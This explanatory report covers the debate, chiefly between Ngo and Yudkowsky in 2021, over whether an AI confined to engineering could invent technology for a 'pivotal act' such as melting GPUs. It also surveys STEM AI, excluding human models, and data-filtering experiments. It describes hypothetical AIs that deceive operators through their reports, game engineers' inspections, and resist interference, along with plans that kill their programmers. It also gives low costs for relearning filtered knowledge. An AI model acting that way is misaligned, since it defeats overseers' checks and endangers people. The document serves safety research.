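# Whether an AI Restricted to One Domain Could Invent Transformative Physical Technology

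## The question and where it came from

A domain-restricted AI is an artificial intelligence that lacks knowledge or ability outside a chosen subject. A chess program, for example, beats every human player but contains nothing about any other subject. Some people in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do harm and how to prevent it, hope for a far more ambitious system of this kind. It would have enough knowledge of chemistry, physics or engineering to invent transformative physical technology, meaning hardware, materials or molecular machines that would greatly change what their owner can do, but too little knowledge of people to deceive them and too little of politics or computer security to seize power.

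Others doubt that anyone could build such an AI. They argue that invention at that level takes general goal-directed reasoning, experiments, strategic judgment and broad knowledge, so the AI would either not stay restricted to one domain or fail to invent the technology. The idea goes back at least to 2015, but the best-known argument about it was in autumn 2021 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, and Richard Ngo, a younger researcher who was more hopeful.

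### Models, training and agents

Most of the AI systems in this debate are machine-learning models. A model is a large mathematical function that turns input numbers, which may encode a sentence or a molecule, into output numbers, which may encode the next word or the molecule's shape. The output depends on the input and on the model's parameters, adjustable numbers of which a large model has billions. Developers start with random parameter values, run the model on an example and compute the loss, a score for how far the output fell from the right one. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates a small change to each parameter that would lower the loss, and makes all the changes together. Training repeats this process over an enormous number of examples.

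The examples and the score determine what kind of model training produces. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, a specialised model, to predict a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the system that Ngo and Yudkowsky mentioned most often, to predict the next fragment of text. Because people write about nearly everything, its abilities were broad, if often shallow. A third method, reinforcement learning, lets a model act and adjusts its parameters to make rewarded actions more likely.

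In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan described a narrow intelligence as something that can do one specific task, and a general intelligence as something that can do many, including tasks it has not practiced. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence. Ngo hoped intelligence would turn out to be like energy, which things can have more or less of, and which people used long before they had a precise concept of it.

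An agent is a system that acts in a loop. It receives a goal, takes an action such as running a program or ordering a chemical, and uses the result to choose the next action. The same language model can be used in a chatbot or in an agent, which adds the loop and the tools. Agents built on language models barely existed in 2021, when Ngo could cite GPT-3 as a model that had wide knowledge but became incoherent if it ran for long.

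### The 2021 conversations

The argument took place in private chat channels that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set up for it. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Nate Soares, its director at the time, moderated. Other participants listed on the series' Effective Altruism Forum page, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, are Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. Ngo was at OpenAI by the time the logs appeared.

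Rob Bensinger edited the logs and posted them on the forum LessWrong as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. MIRI also posted them on its own blog and two other forums. It corrected most typing errors but otherwise left the logs raw so that outsiders could see how such debates really go. Barnett (2025), in the audio edition, dates the last post to 28 February 2022. Much of the series is about how fast AI would advance, but three parts bear directly on AI inventors restricted to one domain: the opening exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky from 5 to 12 September, a document Ngo wrote on 25 September with the others' comments in the margin, and a conversation about scientific reasoning on 4 October.

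Yudkowsky asked readers not to report any remark in the logs as his "main" argument, because what he said depended on where the other person had got stuck. The warning is fair, since the logs are good evidence of how someone answered a particular question but weaker evidence of the basis for their whole case.

### The pivotal act

Interest in a restricted inventor comes from the belief that somebody would have to use it for a pivotal act, an action that changes the world's situation enough to end the period in which someone could build an AI that destroys it. Yudkowsky explained to Ngo on 5 September 2021 why he thought such an act was necessary. His argument starts from the moment when AGI becomes possible and its builders could scale it up to a lethal level. In the best case, only a few groups would have it for between three months and two years, and all of them might be careful. Then the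 know-how spreads, and a less careful group scales its system up too far. Because the first groups' restraint can't prevent this, he concluded that one of them must use the interval to do something that can. It must use AI to do so, he argued, because if people could manage it unaided, they could do it today.

In June 2022 Yudkowsky restated this in an essay, *AGI Ruin*, and added two points. The first was that if all the powerful actors agreed to hold back, this would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped everywhere. The second was that a system that is safe because it is weak does not help. He wrote that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not prevent a competitor from destroying the world six months later. He concluded that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning pivotal acts that an AI too weak to be dangerous could make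 possible.

The term itself is older. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a LessWrong post, traces it to a 2015 entry on Arbital, a website for technical explanations, which defined pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry warned that people would be tempted to stretch the term to cover anything vaguely useful, and the post complains that they did, for instance by applying it to measures that only delay AGI for some years. One commenter replied that a delay could count if somebody had a plan for using the time. For a while the term also covered ways of destroying the world. A comment in *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* called that confusing, since people in conversation nearly always meant good acts that end the period of danger. This report uses the term in that sense.

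Not everyone accepts that safety has to come from a single act. Ngo remarked that the framing "builds in doom by default", but accepted it for the sake of discussion. Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agreed that humanity should make a large change of course but wanted humanity as a whole to bring it about. Critch argued that an institution's willingness to carry out such an act alone does damage in itself, and that this damage might outweigh the benefit or prevent the act. A commenter on the LessWrong post made a comparison to nuclear power plants, whose safety comes mostly from many overlapping protections and very little from heroic interventions. A defender of the term answered that we can learn little about AGI from general lessons about complex systems, because AGI has no precedent.

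This dispute affects how capable the inventor must be. If one invention has to end the danger by itself, as Yudkowsky's side of the argument assumes throughout, the inventor must be extraordinarily capable. If the invention only has to add one protection among many, a much weaker machine might be worth having, and the case for restricting it looks easier to make.

### Melting the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to build nanosystems that melt all the world's GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the computing when developers train a large model. A nanosystem is a machine built with atomic precision from molecular parts. These would copy themselves, work in the open air, and do nothing except find and melt GPUs. No one has made anything like this. Yudkowsky had in mind a blueprint something like *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book by the engineer Eric Drexler,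 with any errors corrected.

Yudkowsky offered melting GPUs as an example, not as his plan. He told Ngo that it showed roughly how much power a pivotal act needs and how far outside acceptable politics such an act lies, and that he had a different act in mind that would be easier to carry out safely. Machines loose in the open would meet endless complications, he thought, and getting an AI to handle all of them as intended would be needlessly hard. *AGI Ruin* calls the example "a mild overestimate" of the power required. If it were not an overestimate, he reasoned, melting GPUs would be the least demanding pivotal act, and he could not disown it.

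Yudkowsky did not say what the other act was. The whole debate about restricted inventors is therefore based on a stand-in for the act he favoured, and readers cannot check whether that act would require more invention, less, or a different kind.

Readers found problems with the stand-in. They pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the work GPUs do, that chip designers could study the nanosystems and disguise new chips from them, and that a government would probably arrest the team and take its AI. Yudkowsky replied that anyone with machines like these could take whatever further steps were needed, including preventing new computers with more than one GPU on a network. He conceded that he saw no realistic way that a company or government would come to authorise such a thing.

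### Why a restricted inventor would matter

Ngo first suggested a different pivotal act, using AI to make progress faster than humans can on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than building nanosystems, because an AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He still called engineering nanosystems lethally dangerous, but less so. He hoped that if humanity survived at all, it would be by running a powerful AI only on problems like nanosystem engineering.

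An AI that knows only engineering is appealing because it would lack two abilities. One is human modelling, the ability to represent and predict what people believe, want and do, which an AI would need to plan a deception. The other is the ability to write better AI, which it would need to make itself stronger. If a domain-restricted AI could supply the technology for a pivotal act, nobody would have to build a system with either ability before the danger had passed.

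The 2015 definition already included an example of this sort, in which an AI can construct molecular machines but its builders have kept it from modelling human minds in any detail. They ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs the copies at high speed. The AI builds it, and fifty researchers then think 10,000 times faster than before, so each gets about 27 years of work out of one ordinary day. The entry counted this as pivotal because it gives people a great deal of time to solve the alignment problem, though it does not solve the problem itself. According to the same entry, the central question for limited AI is which act would let an AI do one thing and not others, and so be much safer to build.

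An AI confined to mathematics would be safer still. Yudkowsky said that if proving some theorem would save the world, he would switch to that research at once, because a powerful theorem-prover could plausibly do without much of the reasoning that worried him, but he knew of no such theorem. In a marginal comment in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, dated 25 September 2021, he wrote that he could well imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before any catastrophe. He considered designing nanomachinery a different order of problem, and the only one of the two with a path to a pivotal act. Ngo also expected superhuman theorem-proving from systems well short of AGI, so success in mathematics alone would not favour either side of their disagreement, which was about physical technology.

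### Four stages of an invention

"Inventing" covers several kinds of work, and an AI might manage some of them under a restriction that rules out others. An ordinary product such as a new battery illustrates four stages of this work.

Someone first has to choose which technology to develop. A company could work on a lighter battery for aircraft or a cheaper one that stores solar power overnight. It might choose the cheaper one because it expects electricity firms to buy it, and use sodium rather than lithium because sodium is abundant. These choices depend on judgments about markets, rivals and supply as much as about chemistry.

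The company's chemists then look for two electrodes and an electrolyte, the substance that carries charged atoms between them. They estimate each design's voltage and stored energy with a simulator, a program that predicts how the design would behave.

Then they build small cells and learn from experiments on them. After two hundred charges, the cells hold far less energy than the simulator predicted. The chemists open one, find a crust on an electrode, suspect a trace of water in the electrolyte, and make a drier batch to see whether the crust goes away. Much of what they need to know wasn't in any textbook when they started.

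Last, the company has to produce and deploy the battery. A powder that behaves well in gram quantities may clump when it is made by the tonne. The company also has to find suppliers, pass fire tests and persuade customers, and a problem with any of these can force the chemists to revise the design.

The GPU example has the same four stages: judging that destroying the chips would end the danger, designing the molecular machines, finding where the design fails, and making and releasing enough of them. Readers' objections, about disguised chips and governments that would seize the AI, all concern the first and last stages. The most modest hope for a domain-restricted AI is that it would do only the middle two stages, while people do the others. That leaves open whether giving the AI those two stages would be safe, and whether people could do their share.

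### The opening positions

Yudkowsky was asked whether an AI could be good only at designing nanosystems, without also being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people. He answered, "Perhaps, but not by default", and added that he did not know how to build such an AI. He expected the abilities needed for this design work to carry over to other subjects, and he thought the danger came from the search for plans that work, whatever the plans are about. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), a later report on MIRI's website, makes a similar argument about research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which it says would require an AI to overcome many new and varied obstacles.

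Ngo noted that AI systems far less general than people had thought necessary had succeeded at chess, Go and predicting protein shapes. He expected the same for programming and many types of scientific research. If he was right, AI could do a great deal of superhuman science before anyone built a system able to take over the world.

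## What it means to restrict an AI to a domain

An AI that could invent molecular machines would need to know far more than a chess program does, so its builders would have to decide what to leave out and how. The proposed methods limit quite different things, and some would not produce a domain-restricted AI.

### Five things to limit

Builders can limit an AI's training data, for instance by giving it only crystal structures. They can also limit the subjects it can represent and predict, but controlling the data only partly achieves this, because a model can work out facts not stated in its data. They can limit its objective by rewarding it for one kind of result, such as a correctly predicted measurement. They can limit its outputs and tools. A system that can only return a list of atomic positions has fewer ways to affect the world than one that can send email or order chemicals. Builders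 can also limit the length of the AI's plans, so that it answers a question and stops instead of working on a project for weeks.

None of these limits implies the others. An AI rewarded only for designing strong materials might still find it useful to know which designs its operators will approve. A system that answers one question at a time can contain as much knowledge of psychology as one that runs for a month.

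### Lacking an ability and declining to use it

Many AI systems have abilities they don't use, because their training taught them to refuse or other software blocks the attempt. Such systems are not domain-restricted, and the abilities can come back into use. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently defeat the older methods of making a language model's safeguards hard to remove.

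The distinction is less sharp for an AI that keeps learning. An AI with no skill at persuasion has a reason to learn it if it can teach itself new subjects and persuasion would help with its task. Its builders would therefore have to maintain the restriction both during training and while the AI is in use.

A protein-structure predictor such as AlphaFold 2 lacks the ability to model people, and no change of instructions would make it produce a business plan. It is also far from being an inventor, because someone else has to decide which protein would be worth making.

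Developers make a chemistry-tuned language model by training it on general text and then fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training on chemistry. The model gets better at chemistry but keeps most of what it learned about people. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's underlying abilities and rarely alters them.

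Giving a general agent only chemistry tools limits what it can do directly, but not what it knows. It can run a simulator or start a reaction but can't browse the web. It still writes reports that people read, and it understands people well enough that it could use those reports to mislead its operators about what a compound does.

| | Protein-structure predictor | Chemistry-tuned language model | General agent with chemistry tools |
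|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Protein sequences and shapes | General text, then chemistry | General text and much else |
| Subjects it can model | Proteins | Nearly anything, chemistry best | Nearly anything |
| Objective in training | Match known shapes | Predict text, then answer chemistry questions | Predict text, then complete users' tasks |
| Outputs and tools | Atomic positions | Text | Text, simulators, laboratory equipment |
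| Length of plans | None | Usually one answer | Many steps |
| Ability to model people | Absent | Present | Present |

Only the predictor is a domain-restricted AI. The agent is the most capable inventor of the three, and it is safe only if it chooses not to misuse what it knows or fails to get around its barriers.

### Teaching an empty learner

Drexler, whose *Nanosystems* supplied Yudkowsky's picture of molecular machines, also proposed a way to build an AI that knows engineering and little else. His *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) assumes that AI systems can already design better AI systems, that nobody understands how these systems work inside, that companies will use them anyway, and that no one has fully solved the problem of controlling them.

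The first step in the plan is to have such an AI rewrite itself to be as small as possible. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest complete description of a system. Drexler wrote the step as a function:

Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

The first argument is the AI that does the rewriting, the second is the AI it rewrites, and the third is the test for the result. To pass, the result must be as short as possible but still able to learn a wide range of subjects when taught. Facts take up space and are easy to teach again, so the rewriting drops them. The resulting AI should resemble an infant, who can learn any language but doesn't know one yet. It couldn't recover the lost facts by reasoning alone, because facts such as whether the people outside speak Chinese or Klingon are accidents of history. Drexler argued that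 any plans for acting on the outside world would disappear too, since a specific plan has to contain specific facts.

Developers would then teach each copy of the empty learner one specialty. They would control what information each copy received, which Drexler called knowledge metering, and could also audit that information. Each specialist would start every task from the same saved state, so it would carry nothing over from one task to the next. A second round of shrinking could remove the specialist's ability to learn altogether.

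In Drexler's example of an engineering system, one component discusses and sketches the job with the user, and another turns the result into a formal, essentially physical description. Different components then propose designs, test them with simulators, and store the good ones in a catalogue. This separates the component that has some knowledge of people from those with engineering knowledge.

Drexler didn't think this guaranteed safety. Safe components can add up to a dangerous system, and it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much an AI will infer from what its developers taught it. The plan also depends on separating an AI's ability to learn from what it knows, which today's language models don't allow. In 2015, Drexler could point out that a machine-learning method was compact and got its knowledge from data. But a language model's ability to pick up a new subject from a few pages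 of explanation comes from training on huge amounts of general text, and nobody has shown how to keep that ability while removing the knowledge the model got from the text.

### Leaving out people

A less sweeping restriction would keep the AI from learning about people but let it learn everything else. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that safety researchers should put more effort into AI that works without modelling humans. Their main reason was that such an AI's work would be easier to check.

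Kumar and Garrabrant imagined an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. If the AI knows about transit but nothing about people, a design that looks good to the engineers who check it probably is good, because the AI did not know what would impress them. If the AI also has an accurate model of the engineers, the design may look good because the AI fitted it to their judgment. They compared this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, and whose marks are then a weaker measure of what the student knows.

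Developers' mistakes would also do less harm. If somebody accidentally reversed the sign of an AI's objective, so that it sought the opposite of what they intended, the result would be worse for an objective about human preferences than for one about solving puzzles. Kumar and Garrabrant added that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change could turn one into the other. That claim is too broad, because a police department could train a simple statistical model to predict which cases its detectives will solve without getting any closer to building a machine that plans crimes they can't solve. The claim is more plausible for an AI that searches for ways to get a result and can use its model of people in the search.

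Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a genie, meaning an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, that understands material objects and technology but models minds only in a few approved, simple ways. The name refers to behaviorist psychologists, who avoided discussing what went on inside a person's head. This restriction might prevent the AI from manipulating its programmers and make it less able to improve itself. The AI would also be less likely to simulate a person in such detail that the simulation could suffer. The entry calls this one of few candidates for a restriction that makes an AI safer without making it useless for a pivotal act.

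The AI or its monitors would have to notice every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model anything humans had partly affected, a category that includes much of what is on Earth. If people had to approve each new subject by hand, they could not keep up with an AI that proposed one every second. Most of the other work of making an AI accept correction would still have to be done.

Christiano, who took part in the 2021 conversations, commented on the Arbital entry that the idea was too improbable to deserve attention soon. He doubted that anyone would accept such a large loss of ability for safety. He also doubted that the restriction solved much, because an AI that is safe until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it, which would probably cause trouble in some other way. The second objection is more serious because it applies even if the restriction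 works perfectly. A defender could answer that the restriction is meant for cases where developers have failed to find what is wrong.

It is also hard to make an AI ignorant of one thing and good at everything around it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, asked how to build an AI that predicts the whole world well but knows nothing about the inside of your basement. The basement affects the house's heating bill and the sound of its floors, so an AI that had to predict these would tend to build something that functioned as a model of the basement, even if it wasn't labelled as one. His other example was a mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime. Anyone who can multiply 3 by 111 can find the answer, and anyone who knows that a number is divisible by nine when its digits add up to nine can see it immediately. Keeping the fact out would require damaging ordinary arithmetic.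 Yudkowsky allowed that a practical exclusion need not be perfect. An AI that could predict people a little, but too poorly to manipulate them, might be good enough.

### STEM AI

The version closest to the inventor that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed is "STEM AI" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), which Hubinger described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) while at MIRI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract scientific, engineering and mathematical problems, and use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure that it wasn't reasoning about anything else.

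Hubinger assessed every proposal on four questions. One was outer alignment, meaning whether we would like a model that truly pursued its training objective. He thought STEM AI probably failed this test, because the best possible solver of engineering problems would have reasons to acquire resources and resist interference whatever the problems were, which would put it in conflict with people. STEM AI might still be safe overall if something prevented such a model from emerging, and the absence of human modelling could make that easier.

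Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model that pursues the intended objective. Hubinger argued that confining a model's thoughts to science isn't quite enough, because the model could still create other models that consider things outside science. Suppose a STEM AI is asked to design a controller for machines that work outdoors in varying conditions. A good engineering answer might be a program that learns from whatever it encounters, which would include people. The STEM AI might never have thought about people, so inspecting it would reveal nothing wrong. Hubinger suggested two remedies: prevent the model from containing any search process of its own, or make sure that every such process pursues only its immediate task. He was unsure which was right.

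The other two questions were about competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a leading team could train the system this way without losing its lead. Hubinger thought this depended on how hard science turned out to be for machine learning compared with language. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do what people want advanced AI for. An AI that can handle only science is no use for most jobs, but Hubinger thought nanotechnology or protein research alone might bring enormous benefits, perhaps including a decisive advantage over everyone else.

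Hubinger's last objection was that STEM AI, unlike the other ten proposals, couldn't help with alignment, because its safety comes from not thinking about people or about aligning AI with them. It could supply technology that makes the next, more dangerous AI easier to build without making its owners any better at controlling that AI. A partial answer was to use it for technologies that would help alignment researchers, such as the brain scanning and emulation in Arbital's 2015 example. This makes the choice of technology unusually important, and a STEM AI could not make that choice for its owners.

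More recent proposals to limit AI to scientific tools rely less on keeping the system ignorant. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for stopping short of AGI, which he treats as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would have developers build powerful tools that do not combine all three. AlphaFold counts as intelligent but not autonomous or general, and a driverless car as intelligent and autonomous but not general. By this standard, a system with very broad knowledge could be acceptable if it acted only under close human direction, so it need not be domain-restricted. The tools also have less to do than in Yudkowsky's proposal, because they are meant to speed up science and medicine while some other measure prevents people from building AGI.

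### Removing a subject from a language model

When Drexler, Kumar and Hubinger wrote, nobody had good evidence on whether developers could keep a chosen subject out of a capable language model. Since 2025 several teams have tried. Most wanted to stop users from getting help with weapons, but the same methods could be a starting point for making an AI ignorant of people.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. To try to keep the models from learning about biological weapons, they first searched each document for terms on a blocklist and kept the roughly 90% that contained fewer than two of them. In one version of the experiment, they discarded the rest. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of the remaining documents and restored the ones it classified as harmless. The whole procedure used less than 1% as much computing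 as training did.

The researchers tested the filtered models on questions about the removed subject without showing them the possible answers side by side, and the models preferred the right answer about as often as chance would predict. Their general knowledge did not decline. The researchers then tried to restore the removed knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training.

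But the filtered models could still read and reason about the missing knowledge when it was given to them. They answered questions about a paper well when the researchers supplied its abstract. A general ability to understand documents would be a serious gap in an AI that is supposed to know nothing about people, because one stray document could supply what the filter took out.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from the training data and keep biology. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so they could remove a sentence about disease and keep the rest of the page. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest one predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they discarded whole documents,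 the figure was about one thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions the filtered models scored close to chance, and one model's output described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Performance fell slightly in biology and did not fall in more distant subjects.

Filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict a powerful AI. But Rathi and Radford also found that the filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones. An AI may therefore be ignorant of a subject and still recognise that it exists.

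Another approach is to let the model learn the subject but confine the knowledge to parameters that developers can later switch off. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology, about 3.7% of the text, could change only the reserved parameters, which the researchers set to zero after training. The resulting model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology to the level of an ordinary model, against 13 million for a model that had its biology removed by a standard method after training. The method also made training less efficient, equivalent to losing about 5% of the computing power. Filtering out the biology articles before training instead made a model slightly worse at chemistry, medicine and earth science,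 even though it had read all the articles on those subjects.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several subjects at once. An 800-million-parameter model had separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. A developer could give a nuclear engineer a version with the nuclear physics module on and the others off. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the method behaved much like filtering, and the difference between having a module and lacking it grew with model size.

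All these models started from general text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) instead tested specialised models, which are trained on protein sequences much as language models are trained on sentences. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. The filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had little effect on their predictions of other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end GPU and cost $47 to $79. They estimated that undoing the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' models would also cost less than $100 for somebody who already had suitable data.

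The ease of retraining matters most when outsiders can download a model. The owners of a restricted inventor would presumably not retrain it on psychology. But the result means that a model stays ignorant of a subject only while it has no data on it, and an AI that learns from its work in a laboratory full of people would constantly be collecting data about them.

### Keeping one subject and removing the rest

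These experiments remove a small part of what a general model would have learned. O'Brien and colleagues discarded less than a tenth of their documents, and Shilov and colleagues set aside a few per cent of theirs. Builders of a domain-restricted inventor would have to keep a few per cent and discard nearly everything else, which none of the teams tried.

The modular model shows how different the two jobs are. Its modules sit on a general core trained on web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Nobody can switch off the core to leave a model limited to nuclear physics, because the nuclear physics module contains only what the subject adds to general knowledge. The core had 16 billion tokens of training text, or 20 for each of the model's 800 million parameters, while each module's subject had about 40 million tokens. At the same ratio, 40 million tokens would be enough for only a tiny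 model of two million parameters. The researchers could have found more text about nuclear physics, but it would still be a small fraction of everything people have written.

Removing text from outside the domain can weaken a model even when that text looks worthless. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) studied training with plentiful computing power and scarce data, the situation a builder with only scientific text would face. They found that large enough models benefit even from documents whose words have been shuffled. This suggests that nearly any text helps a large model somewhat, but it doesn't show how much a science-only model would lose, because the filters they studied removed low-quality text rather than particular subjects.

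Knowledge about people is also much harder to remove from training data than virology. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but poorly for broad tendencies such as rudeness. Knowledge of what people believe and want is spread across nearly everything written, including novels, product manuals written to anticipate readers' mistakes, and chemistry papers written to persuade reviewers. A filter strict enough to remove all of it would leave little prose. The realistic candidates for an AI without human modelling are therefore systems trained on measurements, structures, equations and simulations, and it is an open question whether such training can produce a system that invents rather than only predicts.

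### How scientific data could reveal people

Even data of that sort reveal something about the people who made them. A table of chemical measurements lists the substances somebody wanted to know about. Many are medicines, and their doses indicate the size of the body they are meant for. Experiments cluster around 20 or 25 degrees Celsius because chemists work in heated rooms. Protein databases contain far more about humans and their diseases than about most other organisms. Kumar and Garrabrant noted more generally that even an abstract puzzle carries information about whoever set it, and that some tasks, such as designing a transit system, are hard to state without describing the people who will use the result.

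Models can assemble hints of this sort. In an experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a language model on distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and it then identified the unnamed city as Paris and answered questions about it. The model's earlier training had covered Paris, so it only had to connect the clues to existing knowledge. This would be harder for an AI trained without general text. Rathi and Radford recall a case that involved less prior knowledge, in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from scraps quoted in English documents. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on data with viral proteins filtered out, and the largest still predicted the effects of mutations in those proteins better than the smaller ones did. The improvement was about a third of that in unfiltered models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI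 Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unsettled whether dangerous abilities can arise in practice from harmless data that pass a filter.

From a chemistry database, an AI might infer that some intelligent creature chose the experiments, that the creature is about 60% water and that it gets ill. To learn how to deceive a particular engineer, however, the AI would need evidence of what people believe and where their judgment fails, and static measurements contain very little of that.

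Feedback contains much more information, because each time engineers accept one design and reject another, they reveal something about what convinces them. An AI that learns from thousands of these decisions could come to produce designs that pass inspection for the wrong reasons, even if it has no explicit concept of an engineer. Drexler's rule of restarting the AI from the same saved state would stop it from accumulating these lessons, but Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out that the developers could still accumulate them on its behalf. Developers who find a flaw in a design also revise the system that produced it, and over many revisions they will tend to keep the versions whose flaws they failed to notice.

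## Whether designing a device is goal-directed planning

Some of Yudkowsky's replies to Ngo in September 2021 suggest that an AI could still be dangerous even if developers managed to train it only on structures, equations and simulations, because designing a powerful device already takes the kind of reasoning that worried him. The other half of the case against narrow inventors is about whether skill at engineering brings other skills with it, and for this he used a comparison with a program that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

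### The argument and its form

Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning consequentialist, by which he meant choosing outputs by searching for those that lead to a wanted outcome, not the moral theory of the same name. A commenter under the transcript traced the usage to a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky that described an experiment with chimpanzees. Food was locked in a transparent box, the key to that box was in another box, and so on through five boxes. Beside these was a similar chain that led to nothing. Chimpanzees could learn to choose the key that started the chain to the food, which requires working back from the food to the key.

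Yudkowsky never numbered the steps of his argument, but several of his replies to Ngo, put together, amount to this:

1. A useful design is an input that leads, through physical causes, to a wanted result.
2. To find such an input, a designer has to search possible inputs by their results.
3. A strong enough search of that kind is dangerous, whatever anyone calls the system that does it.

It would follow that an AI able to design the technology for a pivotal act is dangerous even if it knows only engineering.

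He described the search as one for states that go into a "result function" and then a function that scores the result. In symbols, the designer looks for

x* = the x in X that maximises Σ P(o | x) · S(o), summed over all outcomes o

Here X is the set of things the designer could output, P(o | x) is the probability of outcome o if the output is x, and S(o) is the score of that outcome. The sum is the expected score.

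A fuse is a short wire that melts and cuts off the electricity when the current gets too high. An engineer needs one for a heater that draws 8 amps, in a house whose wiring overheats at 15. X is the set of wire diameters on sale. S is 1 if the wire carries 8 amps and melts before the current reaches 15, and 0 otherwise. Copper wire 0.2 millimetres thick melts at about 7 amps, 0.3 millimetres at about 13, and 0.4 millimetres at about 20. Wires vary a little, so the engineer might put the chances of success at 10%, 90% and 5%. The expected scores would be 0.1, 0.9 and 0.05, so x* would be 0.3 millimetres.

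The same formula describes a plan to seize a government. X is the set of actions the plotters could take, P depends on how soldiers and voters would react, and S is 1 if the plotters end up in power. Nobody disputes that the two problems have the same form, but people disagree about how much of the danger follows from that form.

### Designing without searching

An engineer could also read the right diameter from a printed table without searching. Ngo had wondered whether minds that follow rules might be as natural as minds that pursue results. Yudkowsky replied that reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. He argued that a rule book would need more rules than anyone could physically handle to work as well as a mind that looks at the situation and searches for an action. This is convincing for molecular machines, since nobody has a table of designs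 for them.

On 8 September Ngo offered a different example of thinking without search, the visual cortex, which is the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. He found what it does impressive, but would call it pattern recognition. Yudkowsky agreed, but said it is no coincidence that no animal consists of a visual cortex alone. A cat also has to find movements that end with a caught mouse, from many different starting positions.

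Ngo tried to locate the part of the cat that does this search. Yudkowsky answered that much of the search happened in the past. When a cat misses a mouse, the failure may adjust small parts of its brain, and the cat simply uses the adjusted parts on the next hunt. Evolution had already shaped the brain through a much longer process of the same sort. Each movement may therefore be a simple response, and the responses tend towards catching the mouse because earlier results selected them.

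Developers could use gradient descent to train a specialised model on a great many molecules until it produced a good design in a single pass, without trial and error. Training would still be a search guided by results, but that search would end before anyone used the model. The trained model would be more like a set of habits fitted to one kind of molecule, and it would not search for an alternative if something unexpected made its usual approach fail.

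Much of the disagreement was about how far such habits can go. Yudkowsky allowed that a huge number of shallow patterns might add up to a system that could design nanosystems without ever grasping the wider picture that includes humans. He counted this among the more plausible miracles, but did not expect it. In his notes on the conversation, Soares predicted that systems of this type would neither save the world nor destroy it. He expected the real difficulty to begin when AI could make long plans whose steps all work together, which he compared to laser light. He guessed that Ngo saw AlphaGo, GPT and AlphaFold as evidence that people could save the world without such plans.

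### The outcome pump

Yudkowsky wanted Ngo to see the danger in the search itself rather than in the details of a mind. He suggested imagining a paperclip-maximising AI as a mindless, broken time machine that outputs whatever will actually lead to more paperclips. Ngo recognised the idea from Yudkowsky's earlier essay describing an outcome pump, an imaginary device that picks a future in which some chosen outcome happens and takes whatever action leads there.

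Yudkowsky got the idea from an earlier, unpublished story in which a trip through time had to produce exactly the events that caused it. Those events included the deaths of the people who had built the time machine, because otherwise they would have stopped the traveller from going back. No character or machine wished them harm. Yudkowsky concluded that the danger is a fact about the world. If building nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, a strong enough search for paperclips will find that plan, however the search works internally.

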